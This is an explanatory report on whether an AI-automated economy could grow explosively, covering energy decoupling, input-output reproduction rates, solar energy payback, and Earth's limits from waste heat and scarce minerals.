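AI is the best current example of weightless growth, but it has shown only relative decoupling from energy use, not absolute decoupling. Major AI model providers reported a fivefold rise in revenue over a year in which AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity, so revenue per kilowatt-hour rose about 3.3 times. This implies an energy-output elasticity of about 0.25, compared with 0.42 for the world economy in 2025. If the whole economy grew by 30% a year with an elasticity of 0.25, its energy use would rise by about 7% a year and nearly double in ten years.

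The level of revenue per kWh is harder to establish. World output of about $110 trillion is about $3.85 per kWh of electricity, or $0.63 per kWh of primary energy. AI accounts for 15% to 25% of data centres' power use, according to Energy Central's summary of EPRI's research. If that share holds worldwide, AI uses about 73 to 121 TWh a year. It would have to earn $280 billion to $470 billion a year to match the world's output per kWh of electricity, and $46 billion to $76 billion to match its output per kWh of primary energy. The second range is too low, because it leaves out the fuel energy that power stations lose as heat when generating AI's electricity. If revenue per kWh kept growing by a factor of 3.3 each year, AI companies earning a tenth of what they needed would catch up in about two years.

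The comparison leaves out a lot on both sides:

- It ignores the energy used to make chips, build data centres and run customers' own devices. Google's suppliers and other indirect sources account for 80% of its emissions.
- AI companies' revenue is larger than their value added, so comparing it with GDP overstates their contribution.
- Some AI revenue replaces spending on other software or on human workers, so it does not all add to output.
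- Free use is worth something to people but earns little or no revenue.
- Electricity for training this year's models may produce revenue only in later years.

Data-centre electricity use also excludes the energy customers use as a result of AI. Economists at the IEA and the OECD estimated that the extra growth from AI would raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% by 2035. The effect is small because the growth is mostly in knowledge-based services in rich countries. But that forecast assumes ordinary growth, not explosive growth. AI that designed and ran factories would add to the factories' energy use.

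Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro (2025), in *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution*, report that output per kWh in England and Wales fell from $0.21 to $0.11 in the early industrial revolution because firms adopted steam engines that were profitable but wasteful. They think AI could cause a similar fall, although electricity and microelectronics did not. They also find that output per unit of energy in advanced economies has risen linearly for decades. A linear rise is a smaller percentage gain each year, but if the economy grew 30% a year, output per unit of energy would also have to grow 30% a year to keep energy use flat.

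## How fast could an automated economy build its own energy supply?

If output per unit of energy cannot keep rising by 30% a year, an explosively growing economy has to expand its energy supply almost as fast as its output. It would have to build power stations, cables and batteries at that pace, along with the mines and factories that supply them. If robots did the work, growth would be limited by how long machines take to make more machines and supply the energy to run them, rather than by a shortage of workers.

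Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of essays, calculates that pace from government data on what American industries bought from one another in 2017. Binder, a physicist by training, works at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. He assumes that robots and AI replace every worker and, at first, that nothing else about production changes.

### Input-output tables and the maximum reproduction rate

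An input-output table records how much each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and researchers also use these tables to estimate material footprints. In 1945, Leontief projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's article *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Calculating growth also requires a table of the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

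Suppose an economy has only two industries, one that generates electricity and one that makes machines. Making a machine takes 2 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity. Each machine in a factory makes two new machines a year, and each machine in a power station generates 2 MWh a year. An economy with 150 machines grows fastest with 100 in power stations and 50 in factories. The power stations then generate 200 MWh a year, exactly enough for the factories to make 100 machines. If people reinvest all the new machines and none wear out, the stock of machines grows at a rate of 100/150, or about 0.67, a year.

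Any other division is slower. With 75 machines in each industry, the factories could make 150 machines a year but would have enough electricity for only 75, so the rate would be 0.5. In symbols, the best rate is

g = 1 / (e × p + m)

where e is the electricity needed to make a machine, p is the number of machines needed to generate one unit of electricity a year, and m is the number needed to make one machine a year. If electricity were free, the first term would vanish and the rate would be 2. If factories needed no machines at all, the rate would still be only 1, because the economy would have to wait for its power stations.

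In this example, new machines start work at once, so growth compounds continuously. An economy growing at a continuous rate of g doubles in 0.69/g years, which is about one year in this example. Growth of 30% a year corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.26.

For a real economy with hundreds of industries, the same condition is

x = A × x + D × x + g × B × x

Here x lists the output of each industry, A lists the inputs each industry uses up per dollar of its output, D lists what it needs to replace worn-out equipment, and B lists the equipment it must own. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest growth rate such an economy can sustain if it reinvests everything. Economists call this the Von Neumann growth rate, or the maximum reproduction rate. Sustaining it requires a particular mix of industries, like the 100 and 50 machines in the example.

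The numbers in A, B and D are fixed. A tonne of aluminium always takes the same amount of electricity, so when every industry doubles, energy use doubles too. In the terms used earlier, the elasticity of substitution is 0 and the energy-output elasticity is 1. The method therefore shows how fast an economy could grow without decoupling from energy, but not whether it could decouple. Binder measures physical output rather than GDP because he expects prices to change too much for GDP to be useful.

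### Growth with today's methods

Binder divides the US economy into 398 industries and adds one complication at a time. The "round the clock" columns assume that factories run day and night, as they would in a war, with pauses for maintenance.

| Cumulative assumptions | Rate per year, factories run as now | Rate per year, round the clock | Doubling time, round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and AI cost nothing | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
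| Robots and computers cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| New buildings and equipment take time | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People also consume | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Robots and computers make little difference because they are cheap compared with the work they do. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot body works nearly every hour of the year, as many hours as about four people. Using the same figure for the brain's computing power as Erdil and Besiroglu, he concludes that one $425,000 server could do the thinking of more than 100 workers. If robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much computing, the round-the-clock rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46. Robots slow growth far more in Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, which gives each AI worker a $100,000 robot, while Binder's robots cost about $7,500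 per human worker replaced.

Scarcer ores would also have only a small effect, since mining is about 1% of output. Among bulk metals, the problem is worst for copper. Miners now dig ore that is about 0.5% copper, and nearly all the copper ever extracted is still in use, so doubling the economy's equipment would mean mining about as much copper as has ever been mined. Binder estimates that copper mines would then need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne, rising to 3.3 times for an economy ten times as large. Builders could switch to aluminium for most wiring. More expensive metals would lower the maximum rate by only about 0.02.

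Oil is a harder problem. Building a second copy of the world's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. An economy that grew more than a few times larger would have to run on electricity or burn gas and coal, with severe effects on the climate. Binder calculates that an all-electric economy would grow at a rate of 0.45 a year with solar power and batteries, or 0.50 with nuclear power, compared with 0.79 with fossil fuels. These figures use equipment costs projected for 2030 and leave out construction delays and consumption. They also assume only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agreed is far too little for reliable solar power after a reader objected in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

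Construction delays slow growth because materials sit unused in unfinished factories while the rest of the economy doubles. Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If materials for buildings sat unused for two years on average, the round-the-clock rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49, even with no wait for equipment.

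Consumption nearly halves the rate. To estimate how much people would save, Binder uses a standard formula:

growth rate = (r − ρ) / η

where r is the maximum reproduction rate, ρ measures how much people prefer having things now to having them later, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. His results correspond to a ρ of about 0.10 and an η of about 1.5. The final rate of 0.32 means growth of 38% a year, comfortably explosive. But if factories ran only their present hours, growth would be 26% a year. Applying the same formula to the solar economy also gives about 26%, before any construction delays. With today's methods, then, an economy that people allowed to run on fossil fuels could pass the 30% line, while a solar one would be close to it and could easily fall short.

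People might save more than the formula implies. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest heavily to keep up with their rivals. If they reinvested half of their output, output would double every 20 months, or grow about 50% a year.

### What the economy would make

At the maximum rate, the economy mostly makes the things needed to build factories. Construction rises from 4.7% of US output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and primary metals such as steel and aluminium from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robots make up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%.

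These are poor conditions for decoupling. The most efficient iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy. If they cut their energy use per tonne by the break-even 23% a year, they would reach that minimum in less than three years. Growth of this kind would resemble the construction boom of 2000 to 2012 much more than the growth of the software industry.

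Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for such growth, because it makes few machines such as lathes and employs many people in services such as cooking. Binder's second essay uses a simpler table of 71 industries to calculate the fastest way to shift to a suitable mix while keeping everyone's consumption at or above its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the country makes so little of either now. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the essential industries to grow because they are already large and new power stations need a lot of capital. Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size.

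If all spare output went into investment and nothing took time to build, utilities would double in 2.4 years, again 1.4 years later, and a third time after another 1.1 years. With half of GDP saved and an average construction delay of half a year, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second 2.3. With only 30% saved and an average delay of a year, the first would take 6.7 years. Scrapping old buildings and machines for parts would save a few months at most, because people are still using most of them and houses are poorly suited to being factories.

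Even on Binder's assumptions, energy supply would grow by only about 17% a year during its first doubling, which takes 4.3 years. That is little more than half the explosive rate of 30%. For output to grow by 30% a year during that time, energy use per unit of output would have to fall by nearly 10% a year, more than five times as fast as in 2025. Industry would also be shifting towards metals and construction, which would tend to raise this figure. Output growth might therefore reach 30% a year only after the first doubling, unless people started preparing before full automation.

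The size of the initial investment matters much less. Suppose investors put a share s of GDP each year into a separate automated sector, which reinvests everything and grows at a rate r. If a dollar of annual output takes k dollars of capital, the automated sector matches the rest of the economy after

t = ln(1 + r × k / s) / r

years. The United States spends about 13% of GDP on physical capital now. If all of that went into the automated sector, it would catch up in about five years, and if investors put in only 0.1% of GDP, it would take about twelve.

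Estimates that start with robots give similar speeds. In Binder's model, the robot population passes 20 million around the fourth year and then doubles about once a year. He compares this with Epoch AI's work on the supply of robot parts, which found that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. It also found that output of established kinds of robot has doubled every 10 to 16 months. Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) concludes that automated factories and robots could copy themselves about once a year. Binder's model and *The Industrial Explosion* both assume full automation, so their agreement is evidence of how fast an industrial explosion would be, but not of whether one will start.

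### Faster production methods

Firms chose their 2017 methods when workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap. In an automated economy the reverse would be true, so Binder's third essay examines how much faster growth could be with other methods that people use now or used in the past.

He is most confident in removing things that are needed only because people do the work, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. With construction delays cut to the shortest on record, this raises the maximum rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. He also considers bringing average factories closer to the best ones, using more robots and fewer specialised machines, and building equipment that is cheaper but wears out sooner. Durability matters little in an economy that doubles every year, because a machine that lasts 30 years is a negligible part of the capital stock for almost all its life. Together,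 the four changes give a rate of 1.28 to 1.41 a year.

Older production methods might raise the rate further. American industry replaced workers with machines throughout the twentieth century, so it needed more capital per unit of output, and its maximum reproduction rate has fallen by more than half since 1947. If robots were cheap, a 1947 steel mill with many workers and little machinery could be the better choice. For each of 97 products that he could compare across the decades, Binder had a computer program pick the best method from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Combined with three of the earlier changes, this gives a rate of 1.7 to 1.8 a year. His central range is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

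These figures are much less reliable than the first ones. For the upper estimates, Binder asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, how cheaply engineers could build each type of equipment, and no data support the answers. The short delays assume that nobody waits for a permit. And delays matter more the faster an economy could otherwise grow. In a simplified economy with one industry, the growth rate g satisfies

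g = k × e^(−g × τ)

where k is the rate without delays and τ is the delay in years. If k is 2 and the delay is one year, g is 0.85. Doubling k to 4 raises g only to 1.2.

A reader of the essay got much faster growth from a design for a machine shop that copies itself. The shop took about a year to double in his first version, but only five weeks after he shrank the machines and their products to a fifth of their size and had them run nonstop. Smaller parts take less time to cut and move. The shop would have to use some of its capacity to build full-sized goods, and he had not worked out how much.

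### Why growth cannot outrun energy payback

An energy system needs energy to build. Its energy payback time, T, is how long it must run to produce that much. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, T is ten days. Even if panels needed nothing but energy, and all their energy went into making more panels, the number of panels could grow by no more than a tenth each day. In general, if an economy spends a share f of its energy on expanding the energy supply, that supply grows at a rate of

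g = f / T

Since f cannot exceed 1, growth cannot exceed 1/T. This is the same limit as in the two-industry economy when factories need no machines.

Binder applied this to an automated version of the 2017 economy, without offices and with factories running round the clock. With fossil fuels, the payback time is 0.11 years for oil and gas extraction and 0.08 years for power generation, and the economy's maximum reproduction rate is 1.15 a year. Replacing fossil fuels with electricity from today's large solar farms raises the payback time of power generation to 1.57 years, which alone limits the reproduction rate to 0.64 a year. The economy also has to build everything else, so its maximum rate drops to 0.48 a year.

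The payback time also affects how much energy would be left for other uses. At 30% growth and a payback time of 1.57 years, an economy would have to use at least 41% of its electricity to build more solar power. Other researchers estimate a payback time of around one year for present-day energy systems, which would lower the share to 26%. That would leave enough energy for explosive growth, but today's slow-growing economy uses a much smaller share of its energy this way.

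Even if energy were free in the fossil-fuel economy, the maximum rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit it.

### A solar system designed to copy itself

Most of a solar panel's mass is there so it can survive 25 years outdoors. Binder asked what an energy system would look like if each part had to last only one year and engineers optimized only for payback time. He chose solar power because fossil fuels run out and heat the climate, while nuclear plants take a long time to build.

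The panel in this design is a plastic film, rolled out over the ground like farm sheeting and held down with steel staples. It contains two layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very well. A square metre weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 MJ to make. In a sunny place it would deliver 40 watts on average, which is 200 watts of sunlight multiplied by 25% efficiency and by 0.8 for dust, heat and other losses. At that rate, it would take about 28 hours to generate the energy used to make it.

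The rest of the system takes much more energy to make than the panels. Making all the parts needed to supply electricity at night and 1,000 kilometres away takes 0.90 MJ per watt delivered. A watt is a joule per second, so the system delivers that much energy in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days. Cables, towers and converters account for nearly two-thirds of the energy used to make the system, and the panels and batteries for less than a fifth each. If every material took only the thermodynamic minimum energy to produce, the system would still take 3.4 days to deliver as much energy as was used to make it.

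This calculation leaves out the factories. An aluminium smelting cell that lasts a year embodies about 2.6 million MJ, and processes enough metal to match that figure in 16 days. Normally such a cell runs for so long that its own energy cost hardly matters. In an economy that grows at a rate g, however, the average age of equipment is only 1/g, so the faster the growth, the more each unit of output has to repay. Adding this up over 36 kinds of plant gives a payback time of 10.4 + 154 × g days, with g measured per day. Setting g equal to one divided by the payback time gives

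154 × g² + 10.4 × g = 1

The solution is a growth rate of 0.054 a day, which means doubling every 13 days. Including the time needed to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Versions of the design without storage or long cables double in 9 to 23 days, and allowing up to 12 days for transport at every stage lengthens that range to between 10 days and a month.

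Nobody has shown that several parts of this system would work as the design requires:

- Perovskite cells stacked in pairs have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but no manufacturer makes them on a large scale. The design needs 25% from ordinary panels that spend a year outdoors under a very thin cover.
- The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and letting the iron rust again. One of their catalysts has worked for hundreds of hours in tests, and it would have to last a year.
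- Makers of flexible electronics protect them from moisture with a slow coating process. The design assumes that a much faster one would do the job.
- Claude sized the factories and estimated that builders could finish most of them in two to three weeks.

The system could still double in 32 days if its factories needed as much capital as today's, so lighter factories are not essential. The design of the panels, batteries and cables matters more, and so does the assumption that robots can install them almost as soon as they leave the factory.

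The two-week figure reflects only the energy limit. Binder thinks that mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much further, but that vehicles, robots and chips might, because their supply chains are long. Growth of 30% a year doesn't require anything that fast. With a payback time of ten days, an economy growing at that rate would spend less than 1% of its energy on expanding the supply. The design matters for explosive growth mainly because it suggests that the heavy burden of today's solar farms comes from choices made for a slow-growing economy, and that engineers could cut payback times well below a year even if they fell far short of ten days.

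Supplying the roughly 20 trillion watts that the world now uses would take about 50 million tonnes of solar panel film a year, less than 0.1% of the material the world extracts. Batteries, cables and towers would weigh much more, and a few scarce elements and the available land would eventually limit the system's size.

### The fastest real build-outs

Solar power has already grown at an explosive rate. The world's installed capacity passed one trillion watts in 2022 and two trillion in late 2024, doubling in about two and a half years. In China, capacity grew by 55% in 2023 and 45% in 2024, according to the country's National Energy Administration. Binder calculates similar rates for a solar economy using present methods, so his figures for the solar industry itself seem physically reasonable.

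But solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and the rest of the economy provided the coal-fired power, workers and aluminium to make the panels. If solar had to power its own expansion and everything else, growth at that rate would take a quarter or more of its output. No country has expanded its whole electricity supply that quickly. China's power generation roughly tripled between 2000 and 2010, growing about 12% a year, during one of the largest industrial booms in history. In Binder's model, with a half-year delay and half of GDP saved, the first doubling requires growth of about 17% a year, and the second about 35%.

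The IEA estimated in 2023 that new grid infrastructure often takes 5 to 15 years to plan, permit and complete, compared with one to five years for a new wind or solar project. Much of that time goes to planning and permits, which automation would not necessarily shorten. Binder's third essay assumes no regulatory delays, and in his solar design robots build a long power line and put it into use in a day and a half. Factories could avoid some of the wait by moving next to the solar farms. Without transmission, the payback time of Binder's design with storage falls from 10.4 days to 4.3.

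Binder accepts that regulation would slow an industrial explosion but doubts that it could stop one, because investors would build in another American state if one banned the robots, and countries that refused them would fall behind. This is a reason to expect fast growth in some places, but it is a weaker argument about world output. The permissive places would still need ore, land and equipment from elsewhere, and a small country growing at 50% a year adds little to the world total for a long time.

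### Hidden bottlenecks and missing buyers

An input-output table averages over different products. The 398-industry table has capital data for only about 70 broad industries, and each smaller industry gets its group's average. A machine that only one company can make would not show up separately. One reader of Binder's first essay suspected that the most advanced computer chips would be the bottleneck, perhaps not at the first doubling but by the fourth. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of capital for this to matter much, and that an economy could make up for slow factories by building more in advance, though he acknowledged that he had not looked into it in detail. His answer works if AI can run on chips from many ordinary factories, but not if it depends on equipment that takes years to design and perfect.

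Averaging can also make growth look slower than it is. When Binder repeated the US calculation with a table of only 45 industries, the rate, before counting the cost of robots, fell from 0.61 to 0.54, because the coarser table hides industries that copy themselves quickly. It also let him compare countries, and gave 0.39 for Germany, 0.50 for Japan and 0.68 for France. But Ireland came out at 1.14, because the multinational profits that inflate its GDP also distort the table. Monetary data can badly misstate physical capacity, even where the error is less obvious than in Ireland's case.

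Some work might also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could all move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that workers can move this way, but Jones and Tonetti do not. An office worker can learn to inspect welds, but the last unautomated tasks would probably be those that take the longest to learn.

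A lack of buyers is unlikely to prevent explosive growth from starting, but it could end it well before energy limits did. Early in a boom, the economy would be making machines to make more machines, and the main buyers would be investors. They would pay only if they expected someone eventually to want what those machines could produce. Binder estimates that bringing everyone up to the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. The economy would reach ten times its present size in about nine years at 30% growth, or in about three or four years at Binder's fastest rates with today's methods. After that, continued growth would depend on new products, on governments that wanted ever larger arsenals, or on projects with no natural limit.

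In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion to be possible, but objects that his analyses "say very little about its likelihood". The calculations do leave that question open, because they assume that AI and robots can already do all the work, and most of them estimate how fast growth could be if everyone pursued it. Binder regards forecasts of slow growth as, in effect, forecasts that full automation will not happen, which he calls a claim about technology rather than economics. But even with full automation, an explosion would require governments to approve power lines and mines far faster than they do now, and people to save much more than the fifth of output they save today.

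## How large could the economy grow before it meets the Earth's limits?

Construction times and energy payback limit how fast an automated economy can grow. The size of the Earth separately limits how large the economy can get, and therefore how long fast growth can last.

The world uses about 20 trillion watts (terawatts, TW) of energy. Binder estimates that covering all the land on Earth with his lightweight solar panels would supply about 6,000 TW, 300 times as much. This assumes that all 149 million square kilometres produce 40 watts per square metre, the output he expects in a sunny place. The achievable figure is lower because much of that land is cloudy or polar, and people need some of it for other things.

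If energy use grows by a fraction g each year, it reaches a limit after

t = ln(limit / present use) / ln(1 + g)

years. The natural logarithm of 300 is about 5.7, so energy use would reach 6,000 TW in about 190 years at 3% growth and in 22 years at 30%. If it doubled every year, it would get there in 8.

| Limit on energy supply | Multiple of present use | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth | Years if use doubles annually |
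|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on a tenth of the land | 30 | 115 | 13 | 5 |
| Solar panels on all land | 300 | 190 | 22 | 8 |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 8,600 | 310 | 35 | 13 |
| The Sun's entire output | 19 trillion | 1,030 | 117 | 44 |

If energy use grew more slowly than output, the economy would take longer to reach these limits. Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, fitted a curve to world data from 1960 to 2015 and found that output rises with energy use to the power of 1.48. This means that a 1% rise in output comes with a rise of about 0.68% in energy use, close to the 0.7% found by comparing countries. At that rate, output growth of 30% a year would raise energy use by about 19% a year, and energy use would reach 6,000 TW after 32 years instead of 22. Output would then be about 4,600 times its present level. These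 figures assume that the relationship still holds far outside the range of the data.

### Why vast resources last only decades

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, apply this arithmetic to limits ranging from coal to the stars. They calculate the time to each limit as k/r, where r is the continuous growth rate of energy use and k is, for most of the limits, the logarithm of the ratio of the limit to present use. Where k is a logarithm, making the limit ten times as large adds the same number of years whatever its original size, and at 30% annual growth it adds less than nine.

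Fuels run out in a similar way. By their figures, coal, oil and gas resources could supply all the world's energy for about 1,000 years at the present rate of use, but only 21 years if use grew by 30% a year. The deuterium in seawater, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, would last 25 billion years at the present rate and about 150 years at their 15% growth rate.

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years if energy use grew by 15% a year. *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) points out that this is an upper bound, since the planet would become uninhabitable for people long before then. The argument for 15% growth is weak. Nachtrieb and Smith suggest that AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3% to 15% a year, because data centres' use has been growing about that fast. But data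 centres use less than 2% of the world's electricity, so their growth adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to the growth rate of total electricity use.

Forecasts for this decade are far below 15%. The IEA expects electricity use to grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports an IEA forecast that demand will rise by about 1,100 terawatt-hours (TWh) each year until 2030, with data centres accounting for less than a tenth of the increase. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) forecasts that electricity demand will grow at least 2.5 times as fast as total energy demand, which would limit energy growth to about 1.4% a year.

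A small sector that grows fast enough eventually dominates. Nachtrieb and Smith expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else by about 2050, although the growth rates in their own simulation, 15% for AI and 2% for the rest, imply a date nearer 2056. The 67-year figure is based on all energy use growing at 15% from the start. Data centres use about 0.3% of the world's energy, and if only their energy use grew at 15%, the boiling point would come about 39 years later.

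Nachtrieb and Smith's 15% annual growth in energy demand is more plausible for an explosively growing economy than for data centres, since past elasticities imply that 30% output growth would raise energy use by 11% to 20% a year. Most of the extra demand would then come from the factories, vehicles and building sites that AI directed. Nachtrieb and Smith list several factors that might slow AI's own energy demand, such as rising electricity prices and more efficient chips, but they treat growth rates as fixed inputs, so these factors don't affect their projected dates.

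### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, including the energy of a braking car and the electricity that runs a computer chip. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to be warmer to radiate more. Coal, uranium and fusion fuel release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so they would warm the planet even if they emitted no carbon dioxide (CO2).

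Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate the warming from the balance between incoming and outgoing energy:

ΔT = T × [(1 + 4Q / (S × (1 − A)))^(1/4) − 1]

T is the Earth's present average surface temperature, about 288 kelvin (15°C). Q is waste heat in watts per square metre, S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), and A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3. Each extra watt of waste heat per square metre warms the planet by about 0.3°C. One watt per square metre over the Earth's whole surface is about 510 TW, or 25 times present energy use. Waste heat now amounts to 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added.

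The formula leaves out climate feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. By climate scientists' central estimate, doubling the CO2 in the air adds about 3.9 watts of heating per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3°C, or nearly 0.8°C for each watt per square metre. The table applies that figure to waste heat, although the climate may not respond to it exactly as it does to CO2.

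| Energy use without solar power | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks | Years to reach it at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW (now) | 0.04 | 0.01°C | 0.03°C | 0 |
| 510 TW | 1 | 0.3°C | 0.8°C | 12 |
| 2,000 TW | 4 | 1.2°C | 3°C | 18 |
| 6,000 TW | 12 | 3.5°C | 9°C | 22 |

Balbi and Lingam compare their formula with a climate model by Mark Flanner. In that model, heating of 1.2 watts per square metre over the continental United States and western Europe warmed those regions by 0.44 to 0.54°C. The formula gives 0.36°C. Winds carry some regional heat away, so these results may understate the warming from heating the whole planet.

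Waste heat from fusion or fission would be a minor problem for the first decade of explosive growth and a severe one by the end of the second. The oceans take decades to warm fully, so an economy growing at 30% a year could be many times larger by the time people felt the full effect of the energy it had already used. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) reports that, in climate models, a runaway greenhouse, in which the oceans evaporate, would begin with 10% to 21% more sunlight than now. Waste heat would supply the equivalent at roughly 12,000 to 26,000 TW, after about 25 to 27 years of 30% growth. Murphy calculates that if energy use kept growing at its historical average of 2.3% a year, the Earth's surface would reach boiling point in just over 400 years. He does not expect this, because he thinks energy growth will end much sooner for other reasons.

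Solar power adds less heat than nuclear or fossil energy because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. The extra heat comes only from light that the ground would have reflected back to space. If the ground reflects a share A of sunlight and a panel reflects a share P, Balbi and Lingam put the extra heat at (A − P)/(1 − P) of the power produced. For perfectly black panels, this is 30% of the heat from the same amount of nuclear or fossil energy.

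They call this a lower bound, because it assumes that panels turn all the light they absorb into useful power. For real panels, suppose the ground reflects 25% of sunlight, the panels reflect 10%, and the system delivers 20% as electricity. The panels then absorb an extra 15% of the sunlight, which adds 0.15/0.20, or 0.75, units of heat per unit of electricity. A nuclear plant that converts a third of its heat into electricity releases three units of heat per unit of electricity. Solar adds less heat over dark forest and more over bright desert. On these assumptions, covering all land with panels would warm the Earth by about 3°C without feedbacks and 7°C with them, so heat would probably limit solar power before land ran out.

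People could also block some sunlight. Hein and Rudelle cite an estimate that space mirrors with a total mass of about 10 million tonnes could reduce sunlight by 2%. They calculate that, in one of their scenarios, this would let the economy become three times as large. At 30% annual growth, that would allow about four more years of growth.

### Minerals

Some elements would run short long before land did. Binder compares the mass of each important element in his solar design with world reserves and resources. Reserves are deposits that companies could mine profitably now, and resources also include deposits that might become worth mining. The last column shows reserves divided by the mass needed per terawatt.

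| Element | Main use in the design | Needed for 1,000 TW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Resources (million tonnes) | Size of system that would use up reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | Light-absorbing layers | 3.1 | at most 0.19 | no estimate | 60 TW |
| Iodine | Light-absorbing layers | 91 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 | 70 TW |
| Tin | Layers that carry current out of the cell | 12 | 6 | no estimate | 480 TW |
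| Nickel | Battery electrodes | 259 | 140 | at least 350 | 540 TW |
| Copper | Cables and power converters | 884 | 980 | 1,500 | 1,100 TW |
| Iron | Batteries and towers | 27,500 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 | 3,200 TW |

Caesium and iodine would run out at only about three times present energy use, but they are probably the easiest to deal with. Binder thinks engineers could design cells without caesium and extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost. Copper is a more serious constraint. By Binder's own figures, even if miners extracted every known resource, copper would run out at about 1,700 TW, when panels covered a little over a quarter of the land. This is much earlier than he concludes, which is that copper would run short only once panels covered most of the land. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and the design already uses it for long-distance lines.

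These figures cover a single set of equipment, which Binder designed to last one year. A system of 1,000 TW would hold 884 million tonnes of copper, leaving 96 million tonnes of reserves. If recyclers recovered 90% of the copper each year, replacing the rest would take 88 million tonnes, and the remaining reserves would last barely a year. Recycling rates are now far lower, with the European Union recycling about 24% of its metals, according to Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues (2025) in *The Physics of Sustainability*. Once growth slowed, engineers would have good reason to return to equipment that lasts for decades.

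Falling ore grades raise the cost of mining well before any metal runs out. At today's typical grade of about 0.5%, producing 884 million tonnes of copper means digging up and crushing about 177 billion tonnes of ore, more than all the material the world now extracts in a year. If the grade halves, the amount of ore doubles, which requires more energy and machinery, but on Binder's figures this would slow growth only slightly.

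Which metals run short depends on the technology. *Materealistic?* (Mutke, Finke and colleagues, 2026) adds up the materials needed for each plan in 59 studies of how Europe could cut nearly all its carbon emissions. It compares the totals with the 5.6% of world reserves that Europe would get if they were divided by population. Demand for gallium, indium, iridium and tellurium was about ten times that share in most of the studies, and demand for silver, selenium and vanadium also exceeded it in some.

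A share based on population is a test of fairness, since rich countries could buy more than their share. When the researchers based Europe's share on its part of world GDP instead, few or none of the plans exceeded it for silver, selenium and vanadium. Different choices of solar cell and more efficient use of materials changed demand for individual metals by factors of two to seven. Choosing other equipment could therefore avoid most of the shortages. Iridium, which one type of machine for making hydrogen needs, is harder to avoid. Higher prices add little to the supply of iridium because miners mostly get it as a by-product of other metals.

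Abbot and Malani provide a longer record of substitution, tracking world use of 18 commodities, mostly since 1960, and comparing each with energy use. Aluminium use grew by 4.6% a year and lithium use by 5.5%, while lead and tin use grew by only about 1%. They interpret this as a shift from scarce resources to more plentiful ones. Use of all 18 still increased despite this shift. They also assumed an elasticity of substitution of 1 when they converted these trends into changes in each resource's importance, so their analysis does not test how easily one resource can replace another.

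### Limits that people might set lower

Fossil fuels could power several years of explosive growth, but climate policy would rule most of it out. Energy use now releases about 38 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. If emissions grew by 30% a year, cumulative emissions would pass a trillion tonnes in about eight years. That is roughly the amount people can still emit and have an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C.

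Early emissions would also leave less room for waste heat later. Hein and Rudelle assume that the economy stops growing once the planet is 7°C warmer than before industrialisation. If greenhouse gases account for 2°C of that, a world with unlimited fusion power could reach about 7,000 times its 2017 output. If they account for 5°C, the limit is about 1,800 times. Including climate feedbacks, which their model omits, would cut the 7,000 figure to about 2,000. At 30% annual growth, however, the economy would go from 1,800 to 7,000 times its 2017 output in about five years.

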